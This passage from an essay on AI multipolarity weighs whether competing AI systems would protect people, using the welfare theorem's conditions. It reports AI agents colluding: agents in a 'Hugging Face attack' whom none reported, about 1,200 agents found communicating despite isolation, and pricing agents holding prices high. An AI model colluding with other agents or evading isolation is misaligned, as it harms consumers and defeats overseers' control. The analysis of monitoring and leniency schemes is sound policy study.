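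A small defect could have this effect. Suppose there is enough energy for a fixed number of machines, one in a million is at first a mutant that makes nothing for people, and the ratio of mutants to ordinary machines doubles every two years. The mutants would match the ordinary machines in number after about 40 years and outnumber them a thousand to one after about 60. People would then receive about a thousandth of what they once did.

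The critics are probably right that extinction through ordinary trade requires either that some systems pursue goals no person shares or that property rights break down. But competition for resources among many systems could make a rare fault common, so alignment and competition are connected problems. People could also become poor even if every system served its owner perfectly, because most people might own no AI.

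### The best case for many systems

If there were several AI systems, people could at least leave one that treated them badly. Thompson argues that competition between superintelligent systems would limit how much each could take and leave people better off than under one dominant AI. Suppose one system takes 40 of every 100 units that people produce and another takes 25. If moving costs less than 15 units, people will move, and the first system has to take less to keep them. This protects people only to the extent that they can leave with their property, and it stops working if the systems agree on a common rate.

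Having many systems also lets people try different ones and correct mistakes, which a bad singleton could prevent. If ten cities use ten different AI systems to run their hospitals, they can compare results and replace the worst systems.

One failure would not have to affect everyone, either. If ten independent systems each have a 10% chance of failing in a crisis, all ten will fail together in only one crisis out of ten billion. If they are copies with the same fault, they might all fail in one out of ten. But the chance that at least one fails is 65% when the systems are independent. Variety therefore helps a lot when other systems can repair the damage, but hurts when a single failure would be catastrophic.

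Mistakes shared by copies can also be hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when many agents based on one model make the same mistake, their agreement can look like independent confirmation. A hospital that asked five copies to check a diagnosis could become more confident in it without the diagnosis being any more likely to be right. Hadfield and Koh give an example of automated systems making each other's errors worse. Trading algorithms probably deepened the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped about $1 trillion off the stock market in 15 minutes.

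Competing systems might expose one another's misconduct. Competition authorities already encourage companies to do this by offering leniency to the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AI agents, in which the first to report a secret agreement escapes punishment and those that report later get smaller benefits.

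The Hugging Face attack gives little support to this hope. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes one refusal, in which the agent decided not to take part but did nothing more. However, these agents were pursuing a common aim, whereas companies' agents might gain by exposing a competitor. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with systems from a different model family, which would be less likely to share the agents' faults.

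### The conditions one by one

The table applies each condition to AI systems as they were in 2026. The last three rows concern whether people would benefit, and the last is not a condition of the first welfare theorem.

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents decide independently | Unmet | METR found about 1,200 agents communicating despite an attempt to isolate them, and pricing agents often keep prices high without communicating |
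| No owner is large enough to move prices | Unmet | The markets for chips and cloud computing are concentrated |
| Newcomers can offer services based on older models | Met | Anyone can download models that were recently among the best |
| Newcomers can build leading models | Unmet | Companies have needed tens of billions of dollars |
| Agents trade instead of taking | Unknown | Courts protect property today, but nobody knows whether they could restrain much more capable systems |
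| Agents choose what their users would choose | Unmet | Hadfield and Koh explain why instructions cannot cover every choice |
| Agents' mistakes cancel out | Unknown | Copies are likely to share mistakes, but the size of the effect on market prices is unclear |
| People own enough to live well | Unknown | This depends on who owns the AI systems and whether governments can redistribute the gains |
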